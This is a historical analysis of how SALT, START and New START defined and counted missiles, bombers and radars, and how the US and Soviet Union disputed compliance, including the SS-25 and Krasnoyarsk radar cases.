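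Senator Gordon Humphrey, a critic of SALT, called the SS-19 an "obvious circumvention" of Article II. His *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* (1980) says the Soviets first tested the missile in early 1973, but American analysts needed until early 1975 to estimate its size with enough confidence to raise the matter. The Soviets insisted the missile was light. They had never accepted the American definition, so they had broken no agreed term, and Washington soon dropped its objection. Humphrey also says the United States threatened in 1972 to abrogate the agreement over such a missile, but the American statement on heavy missiles contains no such threat.

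The Soviets had gamed Article II by interpretation. They could do so because they had first bargained to leave its most important word undefined.

SALT II defined a heavy ICBM, but in a way that suited the Soviets. A missile was heavy if its launch-weight (its weight when fully loaded) or its throw-weight exceeded that of the heaviest light ICBM deployed when the treaty was signed in 1979. An agreed text, which the National Academies print with the treaty, names that missile as the SS-19, the missile the two governments had been arguing about. The American statement of 1972 would have set the limit at the light missiles of that year.

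The two sides had agreed that any missile heavier than the SS-19 counted as heavy, but Humphrey reasonably objected that they had no agreed figures for the SS-19's launch-weight or throw-weight. The Soviets did not publish their missiles' specifications, and naming a missile allowed them to accept a limit without doing so. START I later set the limit in kilograms. Its glossary, on the Federation of American Scientists' website, defines a heavy ICBM as one with a launch-weight above 106,000 kg or a throw-weight above 4,350 kg.

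### One new type each

SALT II also limited new missiles of any size. Article IV(9) allowed each side to flight-test and deploy one new type of ICBM, which had to be light. A missile was a new type if it differed from the ICBMs tested by 1 May 1979 in any of these respects:

- the number of stages
- the type of propellant, liquid or solid, in any stage
- the length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight, by more than five percent

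Both governments had tried to fit the article to their own missile plans. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States first sought a ban on all new ICBMs, then proposed allowing each side one new missile with MIRVs. That would have protected the MX, the ten-warhead missile it was developing. The Soviets were planning a single-warhead successor to the SS-11, so they proposed that the one new missile carry a single warhead, which would have ruled out the MX. Later they offered to accept a total ban, but the Americans refused. The two sides settled on one new light missile each, with one warhead or several.

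The Carter administration also wanted to ban almost every change to existing missiles, including better guidance. The Pentagon disliked this as much as the Soviets did, because it planned improvements of its own, such as warheads that could manoeuvre during re-entry. Changes of less than five percent would also have been hard to detect from a distance. In 1978 the delegations agreed on the five percent rule, which one senior American official said would let the Soviets make "endless, elegant modifications". Ralph Earle, the last head of the American delegation, later called the limit on new types only "a gesture" towards the limits on quality that Washington had wanted, according to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986).

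The rule did not restrict accuracy, and the United States took advantage of this. Arkin and colleagues report that new guidance equipment made the Minuteman II 38 percent more accurate and the Minuteman III 25 percent. Neither missile counted as a new type, though greater accuracy matters far more than a little extra length against a hardened silo. Another study by the Federation of American Scientists called the technological innovations the United States favored "the loopholes of SALT II".

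After agreeing to the five percent figure, the Soviets suggested that it apply only to growth. That would have allowed either side to develop smaller missiles without limit, and American analysts suspected that the Soviets were planning some. The final rule covered both increases and decreases, with an exception for a missile that became lighter because it carried fewer warheads or decoys and correspondingly less propellant.

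### The twenty-fifth launch and the weight of a single warhead

The one permitted new type had no predecessor to compare it with, and its design was likely to change during testing, so the drafters had each side fix the design in two steps. The number of stages and the type of propellant had to match the first missile launched. The dimensions and weights could change until the twenty-fifth launch, or until the last launch before deployment if that came earlier. After that, no missile of the type could differ by more than five percent from the values set by that launch.

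A state might have tried to game this rule by making the twenty-fifth missile unusually heavy, so the treaty said that the values shown in the last twelve of those launches could not vary from one another by more than ten percent. A state that planned ahead could still increase throw-weight by about 15 percent. Suppose eleven of the twelve missiles have a throw-weight of 1,000 kg. The twenty-fifth can then have a throw-weight of 1,100 kg, and if that sets the baseline, later missiles can go up to 1,155 kg.

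SALT II had a separate rule for existing types that carried a single warhead and a device for aiming it, known as a bus. A bus can also release several warheads in turn, so a state might test a missile with one warhead and add more later. To prevent that, the treaty required the single warhead to weigh at least half of the missile's throw-weight. On most American and Soviet missiles, the warheads made up about half of the throw-weight, and the bus, guidance system, fuel and decoys made up the rest, so a warhead at the 50 percent limit left no room for another.

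### The SS-25 and the SS-13

In October 1982 the Soviets began testing the SS-24, a solid-fuelled missile with ten warheads, and declared it their one new type. On 8 February 1983 they tested another missile, the SS-25, from the same site. It was small and solid-fuelled, with three stages and a single warhead, and could be launched from a truck. When the Americans asked about it, the Soviets said it was a permitted modernisation of the SS-13.

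The SS-13 was an unlikely missile to modernise. The Soviets first tested it in 1965, had trouble with its guidance and motor, and deployed only 60. But like the SS-25, it had three solid-fuelled stages, so the SS-25 passed the first two of SALT II's tests. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States never obtained complete data on the SS-13's launch-weight or throw-weight.

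The treaty let a state compare its missile with any type tested before May 1979, and the Soviets had chosen one of the types the Americans were least able to measure. The Federation of American Scientists thought the Soviets had probably planned this when the treaty was drafted.

In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the SS-25 was a "probable violation" of the limit on new types, though it called the evidence "somewhat ambiguous". Its report (Reagan Library, 1984) also argued that even if the missile was a modernised SS-13, it broke the rule on single warheads because its warhead weighed less than half of its throw-weight. The administration based this second claim on data from only one test. American intelligence reportedly put the warhead at 40 to 50 percent of the throw-weight.

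The Soviets replied that the real figure was above 50 percent, and implied that they had flown a lighter instrument package in place of the warhead. That answer is open to objection, because the rule covered tested missiles as well as deployed ones. But the shortfall had little military importance, because two warheads at 40 percent each would have left only 20 percent of the throw-weight for everything else.

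The American charges made sense only as alternatives. The rule on single warheads applied only to types tested before May 1979. If the SS-25 was a new type, the rule did not cover it, and if it was not, the Soviets had not exceeded their limit of one new type. Reagan's letter to Congress nevertheless said that the Soviets were violating the modernisation rule and had probably violated the limit on new types. Reagan's *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance* of February 1985 listed both as definite violations.

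American statements grew firmer still in October 1985, when the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, confirmed that the Soviets had deployed the SS-25 and called it "an unquestionable violation". The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Pact* also quotes Paul Nitze, by then Reagan's adviser on arms control, who said the missile "doesn't look anything like the SS-13". But in March a State Department official, Timbie (1985), had listed the SS-13 among earlier Soviet solid-fuelled missiles "of similar size" and based the American objection on throw-weight alone in *Memorandum From the Special Assistant to the Deputy Secretary of State*. A Soviet spokesman denied any breach of the treaty the day after Weinberger spoke, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Spokesman Denies Violations of SALT II Pact*.

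Gertz (1986), in *Further Cheating by Soviets on Arms Control Uncovered*, reports that a secret American study estimated the SS-25's throw-weight to be 50 percent greater than the SS-13's and concluded from more than 20 flight tests that the SS-25 was "a completely different missile". Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, answered that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13 and overestimated the SS-25. He could have ended the argument by publishing the two throw-weights, but the Soviets would not disclose their missiles' specifications, according to the Washington Post.

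The pattern of deployment also counted against the Soviet claim. By the end of 1985 the Soviets had deployed 45 SS-25s and retired 70 SS-11s to make room for them and for others on the way, while about 60 SS-13s stayed in service. By June 1986 they had 72 SS-25s, more than the number of SS-13s they had ever deployed. This did not break the treaty, which did not require a modernised missile to replace the one it was based on. But it suggests that the Soviets linked the SS-25 to the SS-13 mainly because of the treaty.

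### What independent analysts made of it

Two American groups that supported SALT examined the charge in 1984. One, the Federation of American Scientists, concluded that not enough was known about either missile to prove a violation. The Soviets had flown the SS-25 only four or five times by then and had encrypted much of its telemetry, and the American ships that watched for test warheads in the Bering Sea had reportedly missed at least one flight. The Federation accepted that the Soviets had broken the spirit of the limit, since a missile first tested in 1983 was bound to differ from one designed in the 1960s. It said the negotiators should have listed by name the missiles that each side could modernise. They had already named the SS-16 as a missile the Soviets could not produce.

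The Arms Control Association reported that American intelligence on the SS-13 was weaker than on newer and more important Soviet missiles. Miller (1985), in *Salt Shakers*, cites this finding and argues that the treaty was clear and the dispute was about facts, which the evidence left uncertain. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* instead blamed an "imprecise" definition. Miller was closer to the truth, because five percent is a precise limit and both sides agreed that it applied. The Americans could not measure the SS-13 precisely enough to use that limit.

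The later tests probably justified some of the administration's growing confidence. But watching more SS-25 flights could improve only the American estimate of that missile, and the data on the SS-13 were still poor.

The United States had declared the MX its one new type, but it was also developing a second, the Midgetman, a small mobile missile with one warhead, much like the SS-25. American officials pointed out that the Midgetman did not yet violate the treaty because it was far from its first flight test. In June 1985 Reagan claimed the right to build a second new type in response to the Soviet one. His May 1986 statement giving up the treaty cited the "forbidden" SS-25 (Reagan Library, 1986).

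### A five percent limit and a ten percent error

In 1980, before the SS-25 flew, Humphrey asked how anyone could check for a five percent change in Soviet missiles when American estimates of their volume were reportedly uncertain by about ten percent.

His question was slightly unfair, because the treaty limited length and diameter, not volume. An error of three percent in both dimensions produces an error of about nine percent in volume, so analysts could have known the dimensions fairly well and still been unsure of the volume. His objection is much stronger for throw-weight. Analysts could not measure throw-weight from photographs, so they had to calculate it from the missile's flight and whatever telemetry they could read.

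Suppose that an existing missile is known to have a throw-weight of exactly 1,000 kg. Its owner builds a modernised version, which may have a throw-weight of anything from 950 to 1,050 kg. The other side's estimate of this can be wrong by up to ten percent in either direction. The true figure therefore lies somewhere between the estimate divided by 1.1 and the estimate divided by 0.9:

| Estimated throw-weight | Possible true throw-weight | Has the owner broken the limit? |
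|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg | 909–1,111 kg | Cannot tell |
| 1,050 kg | 955–1,167 kg | Cannot tell |
| 1,100 kg | 1,000–1,222 kg | Cannot tell |
| 1,160 kg | 1,055–1,289 kg | Yes |
| 1,500 kg | 1,364–1,667 kg | Yes |

No estimate can show that the owner has complied. To be sure that the true throw-weight is not above 1,050 kg, the other side would need an estimate of 945 kg or less. But a missile with that estimate might have a true throw-weight of only 859 kg, which is too low. An estimate proves that a missile is too heavy only if it is above 1,155 kg. A missile with a true throw-weight of 1,280 kg could produce an estimate just below that, so the other side might be unable to prove a 28 percent increase, even though the rule allows only five percent.

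The comparison is even less reliable if the old missile's throw-weight is also an estimate. If one estimate is ten percent too low and the other ten percent too high, two identical missiles will appear to differ by 22 percent.

Errors of that size were too small to make the Soviet claim true. If the SS-25 appeared to have 50 percent more throw-weight than the SS-13, and each estimate was wrong by at most ten percent, the true increase was at least 23 percent. For the Soviets to be right, the errors would have had to be nearly twice as large, for example if the Americans had overestimated the SS-25 by 20 percent and underestimated the SS-13 by 16 percent.

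American intelligence did sometimes make errors that large. Arkin and colleagues report that in 1985 it cut its estimate of the Backfire's range by about a third. It also decided that the SS-19 was less accurate than it had thought, raising its estimate of the radius within which half the warheads would land from 300 to 400 metres. But for Akhromeyev to be right, it had to have made two large errors, both in the Soviets' favor. The Americans were probably right that the SS-25 was a new type, though they could not prove it without better data on the SS-13.

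### START I's test for a new type

START I set most of the thresholds higher, as the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the American commentary explains. A missile now had to meet at least one of the criteria in the right-hand column when compared with each type already declared:

| Feature | SALT II: a new type if it differs by | START I: a new type if it differs by |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | Any difference | Any difference |
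| Type of propellant | Any difference | Any difference |
| Length | More than 5% | At least 10%, for the missile without its front section or for the first stage alone |
| Diameter | More than 5% | At least 5%, for the first stage |
| Launch-weight | More than 5% | At least 10% |
| Throw-weight | More than 5% | An increase of at least 21%, with a change of at least 5% in the length of the first stage |

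The thresholds rose because each government's incentives had changed. Under SALT II, a state that had used up its one new type wanted its next missile to count as an old one. Under START I, a state could gain by having an old missile count as new, because the missile would then escape the warhead number and throw-weight assigned to the old type. The drafters therefore set the thresholds so that a state would have to do serious engineering work and flight tests before it could claim a new type. Moving a land-based missile to a submarine, for example, did not make it a new type.

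START I also addressed measurement. If a state declared a missile new because of its launch-weight, the other side could weigh both the new missile and the old one, or determine their weights by another agreed method. The two governments still had to agree on the procedure, but they would no longer have to compare estimates made from a distance.

A missile can carry more over a short distance than over a long one, so the definition of throw-weight also needed a rule about distance. SALT II's definition listed the parts to add up but gave no distance. START I required a state to demonstrate a new type's throw-weight over a specified range. The State Department's *Throw-Weight Protocol* let the state developing the missile calculate the maximum throw-weight by its own methods, but specified how it had to measure the distance.

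## Counting weapons by type in SALT II and START

SALT II limited launchers for missiles with MIRVs, but even a perfect measurement of a missile's size would not have revealed how many warheads it carried. A closed silo also looks the same whether the SS-18 inside has one warhead or ten. The negotiators therefore used the type rule, which deliberately overcounted by treating every weapon of a type as having the greatest capability that any weapon of that type had shown. For bombers, by contrast, START I and New START counted many aircraft as carrying fewer weapons than they could.

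### One test counts for every missile

Under the agreed statements that the National Academies print with SALT II, the type rule for MIRVs worked in four steps:

1. A state flight-tests a missile with two or more independently targetable warheads.
2. Every missile of that type then counts as having MIRVs, including any that carry a single warhead.
3. A launcher that contains or launches one of these missiles counts as a launcher for missiles with MIRVs.
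4. So does every other launcher of the same type, apart from test and training launchers.

If a state has 100 silos of one design and puts missiles with MIRVs in ten of them, all 100 count toward three SALT II ceilings: 820 for ICBMs with MIRVs, 1,200 for ICBMs and SLBMs with MIRVs, and 1,320 for those missiles plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles.

The rule was practical because a flight test is much easier to observe than a missile in a silo. The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper on verification, explains that American ships near the impact area could detect a MIRV test with radar and infrared sensors. Radar could distinguish the separate warheads, and the movements of the bus also helped indicate how many there were.

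In September 1977 Gromyko told Carter that the Soviet Union had made a concession by agreeing to count every missile of a type as MIRVed once one had been tested with MIRVs. Carter answered that the concession was not one-sided, because the alternative was to check every missile. The exchange is in the Soviet minutes, *Record of Conversation between Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko and President Carter* (University of Maryland Digital Archive, 1977).

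Carter was right about the alternative, but the rule did burden the Soviets more. SALT II lists the missile types that counted as having MIRVs at signing, and it records single-warhead tests for all four Soviet types and none of the three American ones. The Soviets had even chosen to deploy a single-warhead version of the SS-18 first, as Huisken notes in *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (1980).

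The type rule assumes that no state will rely on a weapon it has never tested. Carter questioned this when he met Gromyko again a few days later. He said a state could test a new missile without MIRVs and afterwards install MIRVs it had already tested elsewhere. Gromyko asked, "Since when was the U.S. a technically underdeveloped country?", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. But Carter was worried about what might happen after the test, when American sensors would have nothing to detect.

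Senator John Glenn raised a similar objection with Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, that November. He said a missile might release four or five warheads in a test while its bus had room for 50 or 75. Vance replied that using an untested system would be a very big risk. Their exchange is in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978).

Vance was probably right about 75 warheads, but the risk is smaller if a state only moves a proven set of warheads to a new missile. SALT II also set explicit limits, banning extra warheads on existing types of ICBM and allowing at most ten on the one new type and fourteen on an SLBM. It also required a lone warhead to make up at least half of a missile's throw-weight, which left less room for additions.

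### The 180 launchers at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The hardest case for the type rule was a pair of Soviet missile fields in Ukraine, at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, sent to Kissinger in 1976, reports that they had 180 launchers, all of the type American analysts associated with the SS-19. Some held SS-19s, which had MIRVs, and others held older SS-11s, which did not. American intelligence had no hard evidence of how many held each missile. The Soviets said most held missiles without MIRVs and wanted the two fields treated as a special case.

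If the Soviets were telling the truth, at least 91 of the 180 launchers held missiles without MIRVs. Counting those launchers as MIRVed would have used up at least 11 percent of the ceiling of 820. But the Americans had no way to check. With six warheads on each SS-19 and one on most SS-11s, the two fields could have held anywhere from about 180 to 1,080 warheads.

Carter insisted in September 1977 that all the launchers should count. Gromyko called the issue "artificially contrived" and said American satellites could recognise a launcher for missiles with MIRVs by its visible features. This did not answer the American objection, because if all 180 launchers had the features of an SS-19 launcher, those features showed only which missile a silo could hold, not which one was inside.

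Gromyko still gave way. According to the Office of the Historian, he told Carter that the decision had been "quite painful" and that Moscow had made it given Carter's assurance that there would be no separate limit on heavy missiles with MIRVs. SALT II names both areas and counts every ICBM launcher in them.

Once a launcher counted as having MIRVs, its owner gained nothing under the treaty by keeping an old missile in it. If the Soviets had replaced 91 single-warhead SS-11s in such launchers with SS-19s, they would have added 455 warheads without counting any more launchers toward the limit of 820. The type rule made the launcher limit easier to check, but it also encouraged each side to put as many warheads as the treaty allowed in every launcher that already counted.

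To avoid another dispute like the one over Derazhnya, the drafters required new or substantially altered launchers for missiles with MIRVs to look different from launchers for missiles without them. They exempted work already under way.

### Tankers, patrol aircraft and marked bombers

Air forces convert bombers to other jobs, so the type rule would have been too strict for aircraft without an exception. SALT II therefore did not count an aircraft of a heavy bomber type if it had "functionally related observable differences", which were visible features showing that it could not perform a heavy bomber's mission. The other side had to be able to check these features with its own satellites. Repainting an aircraft would not have been enough, but removing its bomb bay might have been, though the treaty did not list acceptable changes.

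The Soviets promised to give their 31 Bison tankers such features within six months of the treaty's entry into force, which never came.

SALT II set easier terms for the Tu-142, a submarine-hunting aircraft derived from the Tu-95 bomber. It classified Tu-142s "in their current configuration" as a different type from the heavy bombers. The Soviets did not have to show that the aircraft was incapable of a bomber's mission, and they could keep improving it for anti-submarine work. The drafters added that this set no precedent for other aircraft, which suggests they knew a state could use the exemption to argue for another.

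START I's negotiators asked for more evidence when they exempted 37 naval Tu-95s, known in the West as the Bear D. The Soviets gave assurances that these aircraft were equipped only for work at sea, displayed them as evidence, and accepted limits on where they could be based. The American commentary on these terms, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, is online.

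SALT II had a weaker test for existing heavy bombers. Every B-52 counted toward the overall ceiling on launchers and bombers, but a B-52 counted toward the 1,320 limit only if it was of a type equipped for long-range cruise missiles. To keep other B-52s out of the 1,320 limit, the United States needed only "externally observable differences" between the two groups, which did not have to affect what the aircraft could do. In the 1980s the US Air Force added a curved fairing to the wing roots of B-52Gs that carried cruise missiles, so that satellites could identify them.

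A tanker with no bomb bay cannot drop bombs until somebody rebuilds it, which takes time and may be visible. A B-52 without the fairing might need much less work to carry cruise missiles. Soviet analysts could tell from the fairing which B-52s the Air Force had declared as cruise missile carriers, but its absence did not prove that the others were unable to carry them.

Glenn had seen the difficulty in 1977, when he asked Vance how anyone would know which bombers had cruise missiles, since those bombers looked like all the others. Vance said the United States could designate the aircraft that would carry them. Glenn then asked whether every aircraft of that type would count, whether or not it carried the missiles. The government deleted Vance's answer from the published transcript.

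The Carter administration also wanted to be able to put cruise missiles on converted wide-bodied transports. The Soviets objected to letting the United States classify any aircraft it chose as a heavy bomber. Huisken reports that American negotiators suggested minor modifications that would let satellites tell these aircraft from civilian airliners. The Soviets also argued that if a B-52 with 20 cruise missiles counted as one, an aircraft with 60 should count as three.

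Under SALT II each aircraft still counted as one, but the treaty limited existing types to 20 long-range cruise missiles each and the average across a side's whole bomber force to 28. The Soviet objection had some merit, because a side could deploy its full allowance of 1,200 missiles with MIRVs and still have room under the 1,320 ceiling for 120 bombers with cruise missiles. At 20 cruise missiles each, those bombers could have carried 2,400.

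### The 600 km line for cruise missiles

SALT II classified a cruise missile as long-range if it could fly more than 600 km. If one missile was tested beyond that distance, every missile of its type counted as long-range, except shorter-range versions with visible design differences. The treaty defined range as the distance the missile could fly in its standard design mode before running out of fuel, so a state could not avoid the classification simply by cutting test flights short.

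The two sides chose 600 km by bargaining. In September 1975 the United States proposed a limit of between 950 and 1,250 miles (about 1,530 to 2,010 km), while the Soviets preferred 600 km. American designers were already working on missiles that could fly much farther. The United States accepted 600 km but kept the right to put longer-range missiles on bombers. A protocol banned the deployment of land- and sea-launched missiles with ranges above 600 km only until the end of 1981, and it allowed testing.

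Cruise missiles are hard to classify by launch platform. In 1977 Carter told Gromyko that the United States had fired one design from the ground, the sea and the air "because they were the same missile". Gromyko wanted to ban even air-launched tests of missiles meant for ships or land. He said that after such a test the Americans could produce them "by the hundreds and thousands, like pancakes", according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive.

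The same problem came back in START I, which kept the 600 km line and defined an air-launched cruise missile by a type rule. If a state had flight-tested one missile of a type from an aircraft, the whole type counted as air-launched. The United States had already done this with the Tomahawk, which it deployed on ships and submarines. According to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the American commentary, American negotiators therefore chose a starting date of 31 December 1986 so that the earlier Tomahawk tests would not count. The date exempted the Tomahawk from a principle the Americans had insisted on for Soviet missiles in the 1970s, that one test should settle the status of every missile of a type.

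### Bombers that counted for less than they carried

START I set a limit of 6,000 warheads. The American commentary described a warhead under this limit as "not a physical object, but a unit of account". Negotiators assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile and bomber, and each missile or bomber added its type's number to the total. A missile launcher counted as holding a missile even when it was empty.

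For many bombers, the assigned number of warheads was well below the real load. The first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, though the treaty let each carry 20. The first 180 Soviet ones counted as eight each but were allowed 16. A bomber equipped only for nuclear bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many it carried.

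The usual argument for this discount is that bombers take hours to reach their targets and are therefore poor weapons for a surprise attack. Carter had likewise told Gromyko that cruise missiles were too slow for a first strike. But the discount also suited the United States, which relied more on bombers. In September 1990, under START's counting rules, bombers accounted for 2,353 of the 10,563 American warheads (22 percent) and 855 of the 10,271 Soviet warheads (8 percent).

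The SALT II negotiators had been willing to count full loads in at least one case. According to the text published by the American Presidency Project, a bomber with long-range ballistic missiles would have counted as the maximum number it was equipped to carry. Neither side had any such missiles, so the rule added nothing to either side's total.

New START, which entered into force in 2011, counted the warheads actually loaded on deployed missiles but counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, whatever it could carry. Neither side kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers in peacetime, so an inspector counting the weapons on board would usually have found none.

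A hypothetical force illustrates how much the rules matter. It has 200 bombers and 4,900 warheads on missiles. Half the bombers carry 20 cruise missiles each, and the other half carry 16 nuclear bombs each.

| Rule | Missile warheads | 100 bombers with cruise missiles | 100 bombers with bombs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full loads | 4,900 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 8,500 |
| START I | 4,900 | 1,000 | 100 | 6,000 |
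| New START | 4,900 | 100 | 100 | 5,100 |

This force exactly meets START I's limit of 6,000 while carrying 8,500 weapons, about 42 percent more. (It would have been far over New START's limit of 1,550, so the last row shows only what that treaty's counting rule does.)

START I gave governments good reason to keep bombers, especially those without cruise missiles. By retiring ten missile warheads, a government could make room for one cruise missile bomber with 20 weapons, or for ten other bombers with 160 bombs in total. Cost and the separate ceiling of 1,600 on missiles and bombers limited such trades, but declaring that a bomber was not equipped for cruise missiles still cut its count from ten warheads to one.

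The two sides therefore needed a reliable way to distinguish bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles from those that were not. An outward mark like the B-52G's fairing was no longer enough by itself. START I required functional differences, which inspectors could examine if satellites could not see them, but the country that owned the bombers still chose the distinguishing features. The United States and the Soviet Union also exchanged letters setting out detailed provisions for showing that the American B-1 was not equipped for these missiles.

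New START counted every bomber as one warhead, whether or not it carried cruise missiles, so declaring a bomber free of them no longer had an advantage. It also let a government lower its count by taking warheads off its missiles, which SALT II's type rule had not done. But it undercounted the weapons on bombers even more than before. A state with 1,490 warheads on missiles and 60 bombers would exactly meet the limit of 1,550, but with 16 weapons on each bomber it could deliver 2,450.

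In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired in February 2026, if the United States did the same. No treaty has replaced it.

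## How disputes over treaty terms were settled or ended treaties

American and Soviet satellites kept photographing things that these rules, however carefully drafted, did not clearly cover. The two governments had expected this, and in late 1969, during the first SALT meetings, they agreed to create a permanent body for such questions. The Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) opened in Geneva in 1973. It settled most of the early disputes without publicity, but it did much worse when one side would have had to give up a whole class of missile.

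### The Standing Consultative Commission

Under the U.S. and Soviet governments' *Memorandum of Understanding* (1972), each side appointed a commissioner and a deputy to the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC). The SCC met at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session. It had no judge and took no votes. One side asked about something it had seen, the other explained, and each government decided for itself whether the explanation was good enough. The SCC also wrote the detailed procedures that the treaties left out, such as how to dismantle a silo.

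Neither commissioner could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. Sidney Graybeal, the first American commissioner, thought this privacy let the two sides clear up an ambiguity before outsiders decided that the Soviets had cheated. He said so at a closed Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing in September 1979, printed that year as *Briefing on SALT I Compliance*. By then the United States had raised eight questions about SALT I.

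The Interim Agreement banned new ICBM launchers, but in 1973 American intelligence found the Soviets digging about 150 new silos in their missile fields. According to the Heritage Foundation, these had blow-away doors and the kind of suspension equipment used in launchers. The Soviets said they were hardened launch-control centres. Later intelligence supported the Soviet explanation, and the United States closed the matter in 1977.

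Another dispute concerned the ABM Treaty's ban on testing air-defence radars "in an ABM mode", which the treaty did not define. In 1973 and 1974, a radar belonging to the Soviet SA-5 air-defence system appeared to be tracking ballistic missiles in flight. The Soviets denied testing it in an ABM mode and said the treaty did not limit radars used for range safety. The tracking stopped soon afterwards. The Soviets also removed a large net covering a test silo, but maintained that the Interim Agreement did not apply to it.

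The United States gave way in much the same way. From 1973 its crews worked on Minuteman silos under prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet (250 square metres). Earlier shelters had covered at most 700 square feet. The Soviets called this deliberate concealment, and the Americans said the shelters kept the weather out. In 1977 the Americans cut the shelters' size almost in half. The Soviets still objected, and the Americans stopped using the shelters in May 1979. Graybeal considered this the only legitimate Soviet complaint.

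Several smaller questions ended with an exchange of information:

| Question | Raised by | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Had the Soviets opened a new ABM test range by installing a radar on Kamchatka? | United States | Both sides agreed that Kamchatka was already a test range, and that the Soviets had only one other |
| Could the United States reactivate 177 old Atlas and Titan I launchers? | Soviet Union | The Americans described the launchers' condition, and discussion stopped in 1975 |
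| Had the United States fully dismantled a half-built ABM site in Montana? | Soviet Union | The Americans showed before-and-after photographs |
| Were new American early-warning radars the base for a nationwide missile defence? | Soviet Union | The Americans supplied technical data, which the Soviets noted |

In all these cases giving way was cheap. Nobody lost a weapon, and nobody had to admit to a violation.

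The Soviets did admit to missing a deadline before the Americans could complain. They had to dismantle an old launcher for each new submarine missile launcher beyond a limit of 740. The SCC's procedures allowed four months for the work and were meant to ensure that reactivating a dismantled silo would take longer than building a new one. By early 1976 the Soviets were late with 41 silos, and they agreed to send no more replacement submarines on sea trials until they had finished dismantling them.

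The columnist Jack Anderson wrote that the Soviets then lied about finishing in June and took until October. At the hearing, Graybeal called the original delay a clear violation of the procedures, the only one he knew of. Raymond McCrory of the CIA said there was no evidence that the Soviets had ever had more working launchers than the agreement allowed. Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether breaking the procedures didn't also break the agreement, since the procedures defined what the agreement required. McCrory left that to the lawyers. Muskie was probably right about the law, though a silo stripped of its equipment poses little threat.

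The SCC made no such progress on the SS-19, which mattered far more. It discussed the missile in 1975 and then left the subject to the SALT II negotiators. SALT II left the criteria for future heavy bombers to the SCC, but Graybeal told the senators that officials in Washington were still having difficulty with these criteria and had not yet tried to negotiate them with the Soviets.

The SCC also depended on both governments wanting to settle disputes quietly. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, argues that the first Reagan administration heavily downplayed the SCC, and that public charges of Soviet cheating left the commission less room to resolve anything. Reagan blamed the Soviets. After meeting Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik in October 1986, he wrote in *National Security Decision Directive 260* that extensive exchanges in the SCC and elsewhere had failed to correct Soviet violations.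 These explanations can both be true, because the Soviets had less reason to make a quiet concession once Washington had publicly accused them of cheating.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

Large radars take years to build, while interceptor missiles can be added fairly quickly. The ABM Treaty's negotiators therefore worried that a state might build the radars for a nationwide defence first and the missiles later. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. It also limited phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can track hundreds of objects at once. The average power of such a radar in watts, multiplied by its antenna area in square metres, could not exceed three million.

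That limit is low. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) gives the transmitting antenna of the Soviet Daryal radar as 30 by 40 metres, or 1,200 square metres. An antenna that size reaches the limit at an average power of 2,500 watts, about what an electric kettle uses. But the treaty exempted several kinds of radar, including any built "for the purpose of tracking objects in outer space".

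In 1983 the United States identified a large phased-array radar under construction near Abalakova, north of the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. It stood about 750 km from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia. If it was an early-warning radar, it was plainly illegal. The Soviets said it was for tracking satellites and therefore exempt.

In January 1984 the Reagan administration called the radar "almost certainly" a violation. Two months later John Pike and Jonathan Rich of the Federation of American Scientists found the Soviet explanation "fairly credible". They reached this view by ruling out the alternatives:

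- **Early warning.** Missiles fired from submarines in the Bering Sea at eastern Siberia would have stayed below the radar's horizon. A site on the Arctic coast would have given several more minutes' warning of an attack over the North Pole.
- **Missile defence.** The radar had a single face and stood hundreds of kilometres from the missile fields it would supposedly have defended.
- **Routine satellite tracking.** It could have followed fewer than a tenth of the satellites in orbit.

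The remaining possibility was that the radar supported anti-satellite weapons. It was well placed to guide interceptors against satellites passing over Soviet territory, and the treaty did not specify the purpose of tracking objects in space. Pike and Rich warned that letting a state escape the treaty by calling something an anti-satellite system would open "a Pandora's box of treaty chiseling".

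A year later the Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* argued instead that the radar was ideal for closing the last gap in Soviet early-warning coverage and not very useful for tracking satellites. This turned out to be right. Podvig lists the radar among a planned series of Daryal early-warning stations, the same type as those at Pechora and Gabala.

The defence ministry chose the odd inland location because it was cheaper and used space tracking as a cover story, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon. His account draws on a book by two former Soviet experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov. A legal site in the far north, such as Norilsk, would have meant building in brutal weather with no infrastructure. Pike and Rich had considered and rejected the cost explanation because the Soviets were used to building in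 the Arctic.

The Americans who suspected a missile-defence radar also seem to have been wrong about its purpose. They were right that it broke the treaty, but the proof was in Soviet planning papers, not in anything a satellite could photograph. The same antenna can track a warhead or a satellite, and Podvig thinks this one would certainly have done some space tracking, so the Soviet label was partly true. The Soviets were still using the label to try to get around the treaty. The exemption for climate models and drug discovery in one of the draft AI treaties would also depend on what a system is for.

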